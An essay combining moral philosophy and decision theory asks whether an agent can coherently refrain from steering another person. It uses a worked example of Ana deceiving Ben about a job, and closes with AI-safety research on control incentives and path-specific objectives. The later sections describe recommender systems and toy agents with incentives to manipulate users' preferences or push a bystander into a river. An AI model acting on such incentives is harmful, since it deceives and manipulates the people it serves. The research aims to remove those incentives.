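# Refraining from optimising over another person: what it means, and whether such an agent can be coherent and effective

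## What does it mean to optimise over a person?

To optimise over a person is to choose one's actions by how well they move that person's state, choices or welfare towards a value one prefers. A salesman optimises over a customer when he picks whichever phrase most raises the chance of a signature. A mother optimises over her daughter when she plans the girl's summers so that she will choose medicine. Their motives differ, and the daughter may later be grateful, but both choose what to say and do by how well it moves the other person towards the outcome they want. Restraint means not choosing actions this way, even when doing so would benefit the other person.

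Moral philosophers discuss optimising over a person mostly in terms of manipulation, paternalism and respect for persons. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, raises a different worry. If an agent sees that steering someone a little would improve things by her own standards, but still holds back, she may seem confused about what she wants.

### Preference, utility and welfare

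An agent prefers one option to another when she judges it more desirable or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers understand preference as a judgement that explains a choice, while a school of economists identifies it with the choice itself. A person's choice can differ from her preference if, for example, she prefers the train but takes the bus because a friend falsely told her that the trains had stopped.

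A utility function assigns numbers to options, giving higher numbers to preferred options. Suppose a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff best. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent that order, and so do 1, 2 and 300, because only the order matters here. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok then has a utility of 0.75.

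That figure is already an expected utility. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × u(outcome)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this formula, for some utility function, exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that she can rank any two options, possibly as equal. Transitivity requires that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A. Continuity requires that for any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good to her as the middle one. Independence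 requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change how she ranks them. An agent is coherent if her preferences satisfy axioms of this kind.

The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent cares about. Utility measures how she ranks things, and she may rank them by her own comfort, a friend's happiness or how many promises she keeps. The theorem also doesn't make utilities comparable between people. Two travellers with the same ranking and the same attitude to the lottery may differ widely in how much the trip matters to them, so adding up their utilities requires a further assumption about how the scales compare.

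Welfare, by contrast, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is non-instrumentally good for them. Giving to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists say it is the satisfaction of the person's desires, and objective-list theorists say it is a set of goods such as friendship and accomplishment. They could therefore disagree about whether a well-paid job far from family and friends is good for the person who takes it.

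The last distinction is between final and instrumental aims. An agent has a final aim when she wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental aim when she wants it for what it leads to. For a commuter, the train being on time is an instrumental aim, and spending the evening with his children is a final one. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing this distinction with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which concerns where a thing's goodness comes from rather than how someone values it.

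### Ana, Ben and two jobs

Ben has two job offers, one in the city and one in his home town. His friend Ana rates his welfare at 10 if he takes the city job and at 6 if he stays. If she says nothing, he will choose the city with probability 30%. If she informs him fully, the probability rises to 50%. If she talks to him but hides a drawback of the city job, it rises to 90%. Ana herself gains 2 if Ben moves to the city, and loses 0.1 if she talks to him, whether or not she hides the drawback.

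Suppose first that Ana cares only about Ben's welfare and maximises its expected value. If he picks the city with probability p, his expected welfare is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. Her own expected payoff is 2p, minus 0.1 if she speaks, but she ignores it in this case.

| What Ana does | Chance that Ben picks the city | Ben's expected welfare | Ana's own expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 30% | 7.2 | 0.6 |
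| Informs him fully | 50% | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Hides a drawback | 90% | 9.6 | 1.7 |

She hides the drawback. The result barely depends on the values 10 and 6, because expected welfare rises with p whenever the city is better than home. She would still deceive him if the values were 6.01 and 6, provided she maximised nothing else. As the last column shows, an Ana who cared only about her own payoff would do the same. Ben would hear the same conversation from either Ana, although the selfish one treats his move as a means to her own gain and the benevolent one as a means to his welfare.

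### What Ben could object to

Ana may be wrong about what is good for Ben. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, defines optimising as making something as good as possible and points out that the attempt can backfire when people do not fully understand what to aim for. Such doubt weakens Ana's case for steering Ben, but less than one might expect. Suppose she is only 60% sure of her ratings, with a 40% chance that they are reversed and home is the 10. Silence then gives Ben 7.84 on average, full information 8.0 and concealment 8.32, so she still conceals. Her answer would change if she thought Ben knew things about himself that she does not. If an informed Ben always picked the job that suited him, he would end at 10 whichever job that was, and no steering could improve on that. Ana's figures do not allow for this, because on her ratings an informed Ben picks the worse job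 half the time.

Even if Ana is right about what is good for Ben, he can still complain that she bypassed his judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list of ten tactics, including Ana's method of exaggerating the advantages of the option one favours or understating its disadvantages. Few if any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, so Ben's coming out ahead does not settle whether Ana acted wrongly.

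Taken literally, though, "bypassed" fits hypnosis or (largely mythical) subliminal advertising better than it fits Ben, who still weighs salary against distance from his family as well as he ever did. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. That definition covers what Ana does, but it excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people also call manipulative even though they happen openly. Massimo Renzo's account, on which manipulators exploit a person's capacity to act on reasons in order to undermine it, seems to fit best. Ben's judgement works properly, but he is applying it to a list of facts that Ana has doctored.

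Sarah Buss has argued against relying too heavily on autonomy here, because a manipulator typically lets her target make his own choice. Ben does choose between the jobs, but he has misunderstood one of them, and a false belief about his options makes him less able to achieve his own ends.

The literature on paternalism leads to the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines acting paternalistically towards someone as interfering with his liberty or autonomy, without his consent, and only because one believes that this will improve his welfare or otherwise promote his good. Withholding information that he has a right to have is a clear case of interference. The purely benevolent Ana fits the definition; the Ana who also wants her 2 fits it less neatly, because she isn't acting only for Ben's good. Mill thought a man's way of laying out his existence is best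 "because it is his own mode", and one could try to build that into Ben's welfare by subtracting something for the deception. But Ana would still deceive him if the amount subtracted were less than 1.6, the gap between 9.6 and 8.0.

Another objection is that Ana treats Ben as part of the environment, and it applies even when she is right about what is good for him and tells him the whole truth. She calculates the probability of his decision given what she says, just as one might calculate a smoker's probable lifespan given whether he quits. Suppose we swap the two probabilities, so that Ben moves to the city with probability 90% if he is fully informed and only 50% if Ana conceals something. Ana now tells him everything, so he has no false beliefs and all the information his judgement needs. But she chose the truth because it was more likely to make him move, and with the numbers reversed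 she would have chosen the lie. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This attitude doesn't require malice, and perhaps doesn't require a mind, since an algorithm that tests versions of a web page and keeps whichever raises purchases also selects its messages by their effect on people.

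The truth-telling Ana may not wrong Ben at all. Sophie Gibert holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right, and it is hard to name a right of Ben's that an honest and complete account of two jobs infringes. This complaint is therefore weak as a grievance about a single conversation, but it is stronger as a description of Ana, because it identifies what makes her honesty unreliable.

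It also shows why different remedies have different effects. A ban on hiding drawbacks, which philosophers would call a side constraint, would stop the deception in the original example. Ana would then compare silence at 7.2 with frankness at 8.0 and inform Ben, but she would still be doing so because of the effect on his choice. Changing that would require changing what she selects for, so that she no longer has a control incentive over his choice. Researchers on AI systems say an agent has a control incentive over something when influencing it is both possible and useful for the agent's objective.

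### Why people penalise steering

Outside philosophy, people put the complaint more bluntly and say that someone who treats a conversation as a problem to solve makes a poor friend. They object to someone working out how to get her to say yes, or how to seem impressive to these people, when the others haven't agreed to the goal. The objection doesn't extend to a friend who wonders how to explain something clearly or put a nervous guest at ease. People can often sense the difference from little evidence, and when they sense that someone is treating them as a problem to solve, they trust that person less, with good reason.

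One reason is that someone who wants a particular outcome tends to share the facts that favour it, so each fact he shares is weaker evidence. A student who volunteers one grade out of twelve has probably picked his best. Suppose Ben thinks there is an even chance that the city job has a serious drawback, and Ana mentions none. If he knows that she would report any drawback, he can conclude that there isn't one. If he knows that she would hide it, he learns nothing from her silence, and the chance stays at one half. If he thinks she is equally likely to be someone who would report it or someone who would hide it, the chance falls to one third. Ana's reputation for steering therefore makes her less useful to Ben even when the job has no drawback.

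The other reason is that discounting what a steerer says does not remove her incentive to steer. She knows more than her listener, so she can work out how much to reveal to leave the best impression after the discount. People who want less steering therefore have reason to add a penalty, perhaps a small one, though it should be larger where they often fail to notice the steering. Ana raises her payoff by 0.8 by hiding the drawback instead of telling Ben about it. If he catches her one time in four, the penalty must be at least 3.2 to cancel her expected gain.

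Some people factor in the penalty when deciding how to act. The rule in *Integrity for consequentialists* is to imagine, for each action, that picking it causes everyone to know that you are the kind of person who picks it. If Ana followed this rule, she could not count on her 90%, because she would have to imagine that Ben knew she conceals things, and he would then be unlikely to take her account of the city at face value.

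### Coherence and effectiveness

Suppose Ana holds back and informs Ben fully, although she expects concealment to serve him better. We might doubt that her preferences are coherent and, separately, that she is effective at achieving what she cares about. She would like Ben to have the higher chance of the city job, but she chooses the act that gives him the lower one. Her preferences are coherent only if a single ranking that respects the axioms can contain both attitudes. As for her effectiveness, she estimates that she gives up 1.6 of Ben's expected welfare in this one conversation, and we have yet to see whether his trust makes up for any of that loss.

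Decision theorists have some reason to treat these as the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, expected utility theory appears to prescribe both that an agent's attitudes be consistent and that she prefer the means to her ends, and the representation theorems suggest that the two prescriptions are really one. The entry leaves a puzzle unresolved, however, because there are many ways of being consistent and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

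An agent can have either coherence or effectiveness without the other. If Ana ranked silence above every other act, whatever the stakes, her preferences could be perfectly coherent, yet she would leave Ben at 7.2 when a frank talk would have given him 8.0. If she instead preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, her preferences would be intransitive, and a trader could in principle keep charging her a little to swap through all three drinks and end up with the one she started with. But if she never met such a trader, she might still serve Ben and herself very well for the rest of her life. Coherence depends only on how her preferences fit together, while effectiveness also depends on the world she acts in, including what Ben and others come to believe about her.

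## Can you care about someone without maximising their welfare?

If Ana tells her friend Ben everything and then lets him choose, many moral philosophers would say that she cares about him at least as much as a friend who makes sure he ends up well. They would say that by holding back she responds to something about Ben besides how well his life goes, though they disagree about what that is. A consequentialist, who judges actions by how much good they bring about, can reply that Ana should promote that thing, whatever it is, in which case she would still be optimising over Ben, but with a different target.

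### People as ends

Kant's rule, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is to treat humanity in any person always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" allows us to use people as means in ordinary ways, as everyone does with bus drivers and dentists. One of Kant's examples of a breach is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay it that he doesn't intend to keep. The lender cannot agree to what the man is really doing, because the plan works only if the lender believes the promise.

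The selfish Ana breaks the rule in much the same way. The benevolent Ana is a harder case, because she wants only Ben's good, and he may well share that aim. But he can't agree to her hiding the drawback while she is doing it, because once he knows about the drawback, she has nothing left to hide. He could agree beforehand, as someone might ask his friends to keep bad news from him until after an exam, and the Kantian complaint would then be much weaker.

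Kant also uses "end" in an unusual sense. An end is normally something to bring about, such as a finished house. A person already exists, so treating him as an end mainly means not acting against him. Kant adds that a person has dignity rather than a price, meaning that nothing of equivalent value could replace him. A Kantian could accept Ana's estimates of 9.6 and 8.0 and still deny that they determine how she may treat Ben.

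John Rawls and Robert Nozick similarly objected in the 1970s that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A man who puts up with the dentist now to have healthy teeth later gets something back for his pain. If one person suffers so that another can benefit, the sufferer gets nothing back, and no larger person made up of the two comes out ahead. This is an objection to adding up welfare across people, which Ana doesn't do, because the cost and the gain both fall on Ben. But it does suggest a question about who may make the trade. Ben can give up evenings with his family for a better salary because the evenings are his. When Ana gives up his informed choice to gain him 1.6 units of welfare, it isn't obvious that she is entitled to make that trade.

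P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* draws the contrast that comes closest to Ana's case. Strawson starts from how much we mind what other people's actions show about their attitude to us. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help me or held me in contempt, but I will resent the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude, which we take when we are involved in a relationship with another person. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees the other as a person to manage, cure or train. He can feel pity and even some kinds of love for them, but he can only pretend to reason or quarrel with them.

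We take the objective attitude towards very young children and people with severe mental illness. We sometimes take it towards ordinary adults too, to relieve the strain of involvement or to help with policy. Strawson notes that we may handle people in our own interests, in society's "or even theirs". The last case includes Ana, who is benevolent but deals with a competent adult as one would deal with a toddler.

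This describes Ana's behaviour well, but it doesn't show that she must stop. Strawson says the two attitudes don't completely exclude each other, and a good teacher probably needs both, since she reasons with her pupils and also plans how to hold their attention. Consequentialists can draw the contrast too. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's own position as consequentialist.

### Wanting someone's good for his sake

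In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Stephen Darwall (2002) distinguishes wanting someone's good from wanting it for that person's sake. A miser can come to want money for itself because he has long associated it with the things it buys. Someone could come to want another person's good in the same way, or on a whim, without caring about that person. If things then went badly for the other person, she would feel frustrated, as one does when any plan fails, whereas someone who cared would be sad on the other person's behalf. Darwall then defines a person's welfare as what one ought to want for that person insofar as one cares about them.

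So an agent could give Ben's welfare all the weight in her utility function without caring about Ben. But even if Ana does care about him, she may still hide the drawback. On Darwall's account, someone who cares for a person considers that person's wishes only so far as they bear on his good. So if Ana's ratings are right, caring about Ben seems to give her a reason to favour the city.

Darwall argues that restraint comes from respect. When a toddler refuses his broccoli, his refusal may matter to a parent only because forcing him would be frustrating or painful for him. Once he is a competent adult, his will matters in itself, and a parent who still considers only his good is paternalistic in the bad sense. Even if we are right that a friend's habits are harming her, respect is a reason not to press her unduly to change. So care gives Ana a reason to want Ben in the city, and respect gives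 her a reason not to deceive him to get him there. The distinction doesn't settle how she should weigh these reasons if they conflict.

A reason of respect also has a different form. Miller's *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism* describes another of Darwall's examples, in which someone is standing on your foot. Your pain gives him a reason to move, but it gives the same reason to anyone who could relieve it, and he is special only because he can do so most easily. If you demand that he get off, you give him a reason that doesn't depend on his being well placed to improve a bad state of affairs. Ben's claim not to be deceived seems to be like this, a claim against Ana that she doesn't answer by showing that the total is higher.

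David Velleman separates love from the wish to benefit more sharply than Darwall does. He thinks love is an awareness of the value a person already has, and that it lowers our emotional defences against that person. We then notice what he needs and often help, but love itself does not aim at any result. Many philosophers instead define love partly as a desire to benefit the loved one or to be with him. Velleman thinks a lover who consisted of urges to please and to share would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare", and he points out that people love a cranky grandfather whose company they can't bear and old teachers whom they have no standing urge to help.

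Velleman supports this by distinguishing acting for someone's sake from acting to achieve something. A daughter might go to a religious service for the sake of her dead mother, and her mother is not a result she hopes to produce. He can allow that the daughter also wants an outcome, the fulfilment of her mother's wish, as long as she wants it because of her attitude to her mother. A stranger could fulfil one of the mother's wishes, by giving her his seat on the bus, without having any feeling for her.

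If Velleman is right, loving Ben doesn't commit Ana to maximising anything. It doesn't forbid her to deceive him either, since she might see that he is about to choose badly and hide the drawback from him. In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Robert Stern and Daniel Watts object that Velleman leaves too little room for care. Following the Danish thinkers Kierkegaard and Løgstrup, they argue that people depend on one another for their chances of a good life, in everything from a passing mood to trust in life itself. Love that recognised a person's value but did nothing about his needs would therefore be incomplete. They hold that love properly aims at the other's good and can do so without encroaching on him.

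Kierkegaard avoids encroachment by relying on each person's relationship with God, which won't help every reader. But the general point seems right, and it doesn't conflict with restraint. Kierkegaard's model, the Good Samaritan, aims at the wounded man's good by tending his wounds. It doesn't follow that he should use every method that would raise the man's welfare further. Ana, too, can aim at Ben's good by informing him, offering her opinion and lending him money for the move.

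### Three ways to be on someone's side

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also writes on ethics, distinguishes three ways of being altruistic towards another agent. A caring person values the other's welfare, as the carer defines it. A cooperative person values the other's ability to reach his goals, as he defines them, which calls for honesty and fairness. A deferential person defers to the other, which calls for loyalty and humility. The benevolent Ana is caring in this sense. If she were cooperative, she would ask Ben what he wants from a job and tell him what she knows. If she were deferential, she would help him pack for whichever job he named.

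Ngo thinks that each of these suits a different gap in capability, and that people are wrong to treat them as rival moralities. Care suits those who are much less capable than oneself or can't decide for themselves, such as infants and animals. Cooperation suits people of roughly equal ability, and deference suits trustworthy agents who are much more capable. Among equals, care alone easily leads to conflict, even if it is sincere, because Ben values things besides his own welfare, may disagree with Ana about what his welfare is, and can't be sure of her motives. Each attitude also goes wrong when taken too far. For example, cult leaders exploit deference, and an agent who tried to maximise the agency of future people could ensure that they wanted only what was easy to get.

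This explains why people treat infants and colleagues so differently, but being much less capable than someone is different from being unable to decide. Ben's doctor knows far more medicine than Ben does, and we still expect her to ask before she operates. If Ben's claim to make his own decisions depends on the gap between his abilities and Ana's, it shrinks as she gets cleverer, and a brilliant enough Ana could manage him as she would a child. Her intelligence doesn't affect his claim if it depends only on whether he can understand and weigh his options, as in Darwall's case of the grown child. This threshold seems a better account of what Ana owes Ben, although the gap affects how easily she could get away with ignoring that obligation.

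### Optimising for autonomy

Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences* that one can value autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life, above welfare and still bring about as much autonomy as possible. On his view, respecting Ben's autonomy is not the alternative to optimising over him that it has so far seemed to be.

Chappell's version of valuing autonomy has two parts. The first is to reject paternalism by deferring to what a person ultimately wants, rather than to one's own theory of welfare, and by accepting their right to make even imprudent choices. The second is to ignore what other people want for that person's life. Chappell imagines a young man who wishes to leave a traditional religious community in which everyone else wants him to stay. Their wishes for his life count for nothing against his own, however many they are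 and however loving. But their wishes about their own lives do count, so if a curse would kill all of them painfully when he left, an autonomy consequentialist might advise him to stay.

Chappell argues that none of this supports a rule against using people. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. The five have preferences about what happens to their bodies, just as the man does, so respect for autonomy doesn't simply mean deferring to him about his own, as people often say. Pushing him lets five people have the future they want instead of one. Chappell still favours a right not to be killed or used without one's permission, because he thinks a society with such rights goes better. That is an instrumental case for the right, and valuing autonomy doesn't provide any other.

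We can test this on Ben. Suppose the job at home is with a family firm that he could hardly leave, while the city job would teach him skills that open up other careers. Ana now ignores his welfare and counts only the major decisions that he will make on true information over the next ten years. She expects ten if he moves and four if he stays, plus one for today's decision if she informs him fully. With the same probabilities as before, 50% for the city if she informs him and 90% if she hides the drawback, her totals are:

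Inform him: 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.0

Hide the drawback: 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

Ana deceives him about the drawback to maximise his autonomy. She would tell him the truth only if she counted today's decision as worth more than 2.4 later ones. If she respected his autonomy instead, she would tell him about the drawback and accept the lower total.

Chappell doesn't discuss deception, but he has several possible answers. The best is probably that this Ana has the wrong objective. Counting decisions is her own theory of what is good for Ben, and Chappell would have her defer to Ben's preferences about his own life. If Ben would rather have an honest account and fewer careers, honesty maximises respect for his preferences. This deals with the numbers above, but a similar difficulty remains. Suppose Ben hates being deceived, and at home he would work for an uncle who would lie to him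 for years. If Ben wants to be deceived as little as possible, the autonomy-maximiser tells him one lie to spare him many. The respectful Ana warns him about the uncle and does nothing more.

Chappell could also defend a firm rule against deceiving people, much as he defends rights over one's body. He could argue that people who lie to protect someone else's future freedom often misjudge it. Under that rule, Ana would be honest in nearly every real case. Or he could accept the lie and ask why Ana's honesty should matter more than ten years of Ben's life, since Ben is the one who loses the choices. He makes a similar point against Kantians, who say that treating people as ends requires their consent before we harm them, but not before we let them come to harm. He thinks they assume this difference without deriving it from the idea of a person as an end.

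I think he is right about the main point, at least: valuing autonomy is not enough to produce restraint.

 

Wall's *Autonomy and Options* treats autonomy as a good that makes a person better off in at least one respect, whatever his attitude to it. Ana can include a good of that kind when she adds up Ben's welfare, so a defender of restraint has to rely instead on a claim that Ben has against Ana, like a person's demand that someone get off his foot. A manager who overrules her staff today so that they will have more say next year may benefit them, but she hasn't deferred to them today. Whether one should honour a value in one's own conduct or promote it overall is a wider dispute, and appealing to autonomy doesn't settle it.

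### People who cannot decide

Restraint makes most sense when the other person is able to make the decision left to them. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill describes someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the person knew of the danger and still wanted to cross, Mill would normally allow the bystander only to warn him.

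Joel Feinberg developed this idea into what philosophers call soft paternalism. It permits interfering with a choice that endangers only the chooser if the choice is not substantially voluntary, for instance because he is ignorant or delirious, or if others need time to find out whether it is voluntary. Ana can't appeal to this, because she has time to tell Ben about the drawback, and he is ignorant of it because she has kept it from him.

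Infants and dogs can't understand vaccination, so someone has to choose for them, and their welfare is the obvious guide. The carer can still leave some choices to them, such as which toy the child plays with or which way the dog walks. With adults who have lost some of their abilities, carers need to consider each decision separately. A woman with dementia may be unable to weigh the risks of an operation but still able to choose her lunch and her visitors. For the operation, her family can ask what she would have wanted, so that her values still guide the decision even though she can no longer apply them.

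Large gaps in power cause problems for consent even if the weaker person can decide. *Consent across power differentials* gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. She may sincerely want to follow the child's wishes, but she has already influenced them by choosing the setting. She can produce any sign of consent she might look for, perhaps without meaning to. Having more strength, allies, intelligence, speed or knowledge than another person can put someone in her position.

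This is awkward for Ngo's scheme, because the gap that makes care seem appropriate also makes it hard for the weaker party to object to it. It is also awkward for Chappell's, because an agent who maximises the satisfaction of Ben's preferences, and can also shape them, may find it simplest to give him preferences that are easily satisfied. To prevent this, the objective would have to specify which preferences count and exclude any that the agent has produced. *Consent across power differentials* suggests reducing the gap where possible and giving the weaker party continuing chances to object and change his mind, but offers no complete solution.

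### People whose values we do not share

Ana and Ben at least agree that Ben's life should go well. Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, asks how to treat agents who want things that we find pointless. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith observes that a utilitarian with enough power would have a similar reason to replace people, because the matter in their bodies could produce more pleasure in some other form. Both lack what Carlsmith calls niceness, which includes giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. If people don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, although other reasons can outweigh it.

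Carlsmith doesn't think we should simply add up everyone's preferences and satisfy as many as possible, partly because that would count sadists' preferences, and count them more the stronger they were. He adds the idea of boundaries. Imagine a group of law-abiding, friendly people who mainly want to fill their own gardens and garages with paperclips. A neighbour may think this a sad waste of money, but on ordinary liberal principles it is their own business, as collecting stamps or watching bad television would be. Carlsmith calls a preference about what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". If a traveller woke up among peaceful paperclip-makers who did not suffer, and had the power to reorganise their society around something better, he thinks it would very plausibly be right to leave them mostly alone.

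Boundaries do not protect everything people do inside them. Nobody may torture a child in his own living room, and Carlsmith notes that we often justify crossing a boundary by the need to stop a worse violation inside it. He also admits that people dispute where the boundaries lie, and that respecting them is not enough for a good future. If the paperclip-makers peacefully acquired nearly all the universe's resources, he would consider the result a catastrophic waste, even if they had never wronged anyone. People who value love and joy therefore have to promote them, and may compete for resources to do so, within the limits they expect others to keep.

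If Ana only gives Ben's wish for honesty some weight, a large enough gain will still outweigh it, but if she respects a boundary and treats the decision as his own, the size of the gain alone doesn't justify taking it over. Carlsmith allows that an objective could include boundaries, by ranking worlds according to how well people observe them, but he says such rankings are rare in practice.

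## How can an agent's objective rule out steering a person as a means?

Suppose Ana scores each option by adding Ben's welfare to her own payoff. The total is 7.8 if she says nothing, 8.9 if she informs him fully and 11.3 if she hides the drawback of the city job, so she hides it. To stop her, we could change what she cares about, what she may do, or how she scores her actions.

The simplest change to Ana's objective, dropping Ben's welfare, doesn't stop her from steering him. This removes concern for his good as a motive, but if she counts only her own payoff, she still hides the drawback, because hiding it earns her the most.

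We could instead forbid her to hide anything, and she then informs him.

Or we could leave all three acts open and stop her counting her influence on Ben's decision. She scores every act using the 30% chance that he would choose the city if she said nothing, even when she expects her words to change that chance. His possible move then adds 0.6 to each score. Talking takes 0.1 off, so informing him and hiding the drawback both score 0.5, and she says nothing because silence scores 0.6.

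| What Ana does | Ben's welfare dropped | Hiding forbidden | Ben's choice held at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Informs him fully | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hides a drawback | 1.7 | not allowed | 0.5 |

The figures are Ana's own payoffs. Adding Ben's welfare back into the last two columns makes the numbers larger but changes neither decision.

Indifference to someone's welfare does not remove the motive to steer him. Most con artists, for example, are indifferent to their victims' welfare. Ana has a motive to steer Ben as long as his decision is useful to her in any way.

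Forbidding the lie works better, but it rules out only lying. Suppose Ana can tell Ben everything and still raise the chance that he chooses the city to 70% by starting with the salary and mentioning the drawback while he looks for his coat. This breaks no rule and is worth 1.3 to her, so she does it.

Holding his choice at 30% also removes her motive for that trick, but it removes her motive to help too. If Ana counted only his welfare, all three acts would score 7.2, so she would be indifferent to whether she lied to him.

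### Finding the motive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find such motives without calculation. It uses a causal influence diagram, whose points are the agent's decision, one or more utilities, and other things that matter to the outcome. Arrows between the points show causal influence and never form a loop. An arrow into the decision also shows what the agent knows when she decides. In Ana's diagram, arrows run from what she says to what Ben believes, from there to what he chooses, and from his choice to her payoff. Another arrow runs straight from what she says to her payoff, because talking reduces it by 0.1.

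An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a feature X if it matters to her utility how her decision influences X, leaving aside everything else the decision does. To make this exact, take a policy that is optimal for her, and ask what her utility U would be if X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision d. Everitt and colleagues write this as U with the subscript X_d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and given what she knows when she decides,

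E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

To check this for the selfish Ana, let X be Ben's choice and d be silence. Her best act is to hide the drawback, which gives her an expected payoff of 1.7. Now suppose she still talks, which lowers her payoff by 0.1, but Ben chooses as he would have if she had said nothing. Her expected payoff is then 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. Since this differs from 1.7, she has a control incentive over his choice.

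The diagram gives a quicker test. An incentive over X is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. Wherever there is such a path, some choice of numbers for the diagram produces an incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, who wants good test results. She has an incentive over attendance, because her decision affects it and it affects the results. She has no incentive over student illness, which also affects attendance, because she can't influence it. Under an older definition, an agent had an incentive over anything that would be useful to control, so a chess player had an incentive over her opponent's immediate resignation even when no move of hers could bring it about.

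The test shows why the three changes to Ana work differently. Dropping Ben's welfare from her objective removes one reason for her to care about his choice, but leaves the arrow from his choice to her own payoff. Forbidding the lie removes an option but no arrows. Holding his choice at 30% removes the arrow from her words to his choice, but only in the diagram she plans with. Her words still affect him in reality. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and its result depends on the diagram being accurate.

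An incentive is also different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) says that intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. Ana could have an incentive to control Ben's choice and still talk to him only because she enjoys his company. But an incentive and an intention both require a path from the decision through the outcome to a utility, so an agent whose objective has no such path has neither.

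### Leaving one effect out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn holding Ben's choice at 30% into a general method. They consider systems that recommend articles or videos, which can earn more clicks by making their users' tastes more predictable. They would rather give such a system no incentive to change users' preferences than reward it for giving people good ones, because someone would then have to write down which preferences are good.

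They call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if a reward for it is hard to specify. Political opinions are an example, because nobody can rank them in a way that a machine ought to act on. It is manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The method also needs the delicate part to be stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but which a person can fumble with or even use as a mallet without opening. Ben is like the puzzle box if he can shrug off most of what people say about his career, but a friend who knows exactly which fact to leave out can still sway him.

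The calculation starts by dividing the state of the world into a delicate part Z and everything else. For Ana, Z is Ben's choice. The designer then picks a default action, written ā, and works out how Z would turn out if the agent took it. This is Z_ā. Each possible action a gets the utility it would produce if it had its usual effects on everything else while Z turned out as it would have under the default:

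score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

The agent takes the action with the highest score. If there are later decisions, the designer also has to assume a policy for them. The path-specific effect of an action is its gain over the default, U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā), which ranks actions in the same order as the score because the same amount is subtracted from each. With silence as the default, Ana's gain is 0 for silence and −0.1 for either kind of talk.

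This removes the incentive because Z_ā is the same whichever action Ana considers. In the diagram that matches the score, no arrow runs from her action to Z. Farquhar and colleagues also remove the arrows into Z from the parts of the world that she can affect, since she could otherwise influence Ben through his sister. No directed path then runs from her action through Z to her utility, so she cannot have a control incentive.

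Farquhar and colleagues' smallest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary maximiser pushes him in and earns 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, and the score is calculated as if he stayed where he is now, the short way looks blocked whatever the agent does, so it goes the long way. The researchers then made the agent act at random one time in ten. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, because the position held fixed was now "in the river".

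They present this flexibility as an advantage, and in many settings it is. Ana should be able to help Ben pack once he has decided to move, even if she isn't permitted to bring about that decision. But the example also shows how little the method requires of an agent, since nothing in the agent's objective would give it a reason to pull the man out of the water.

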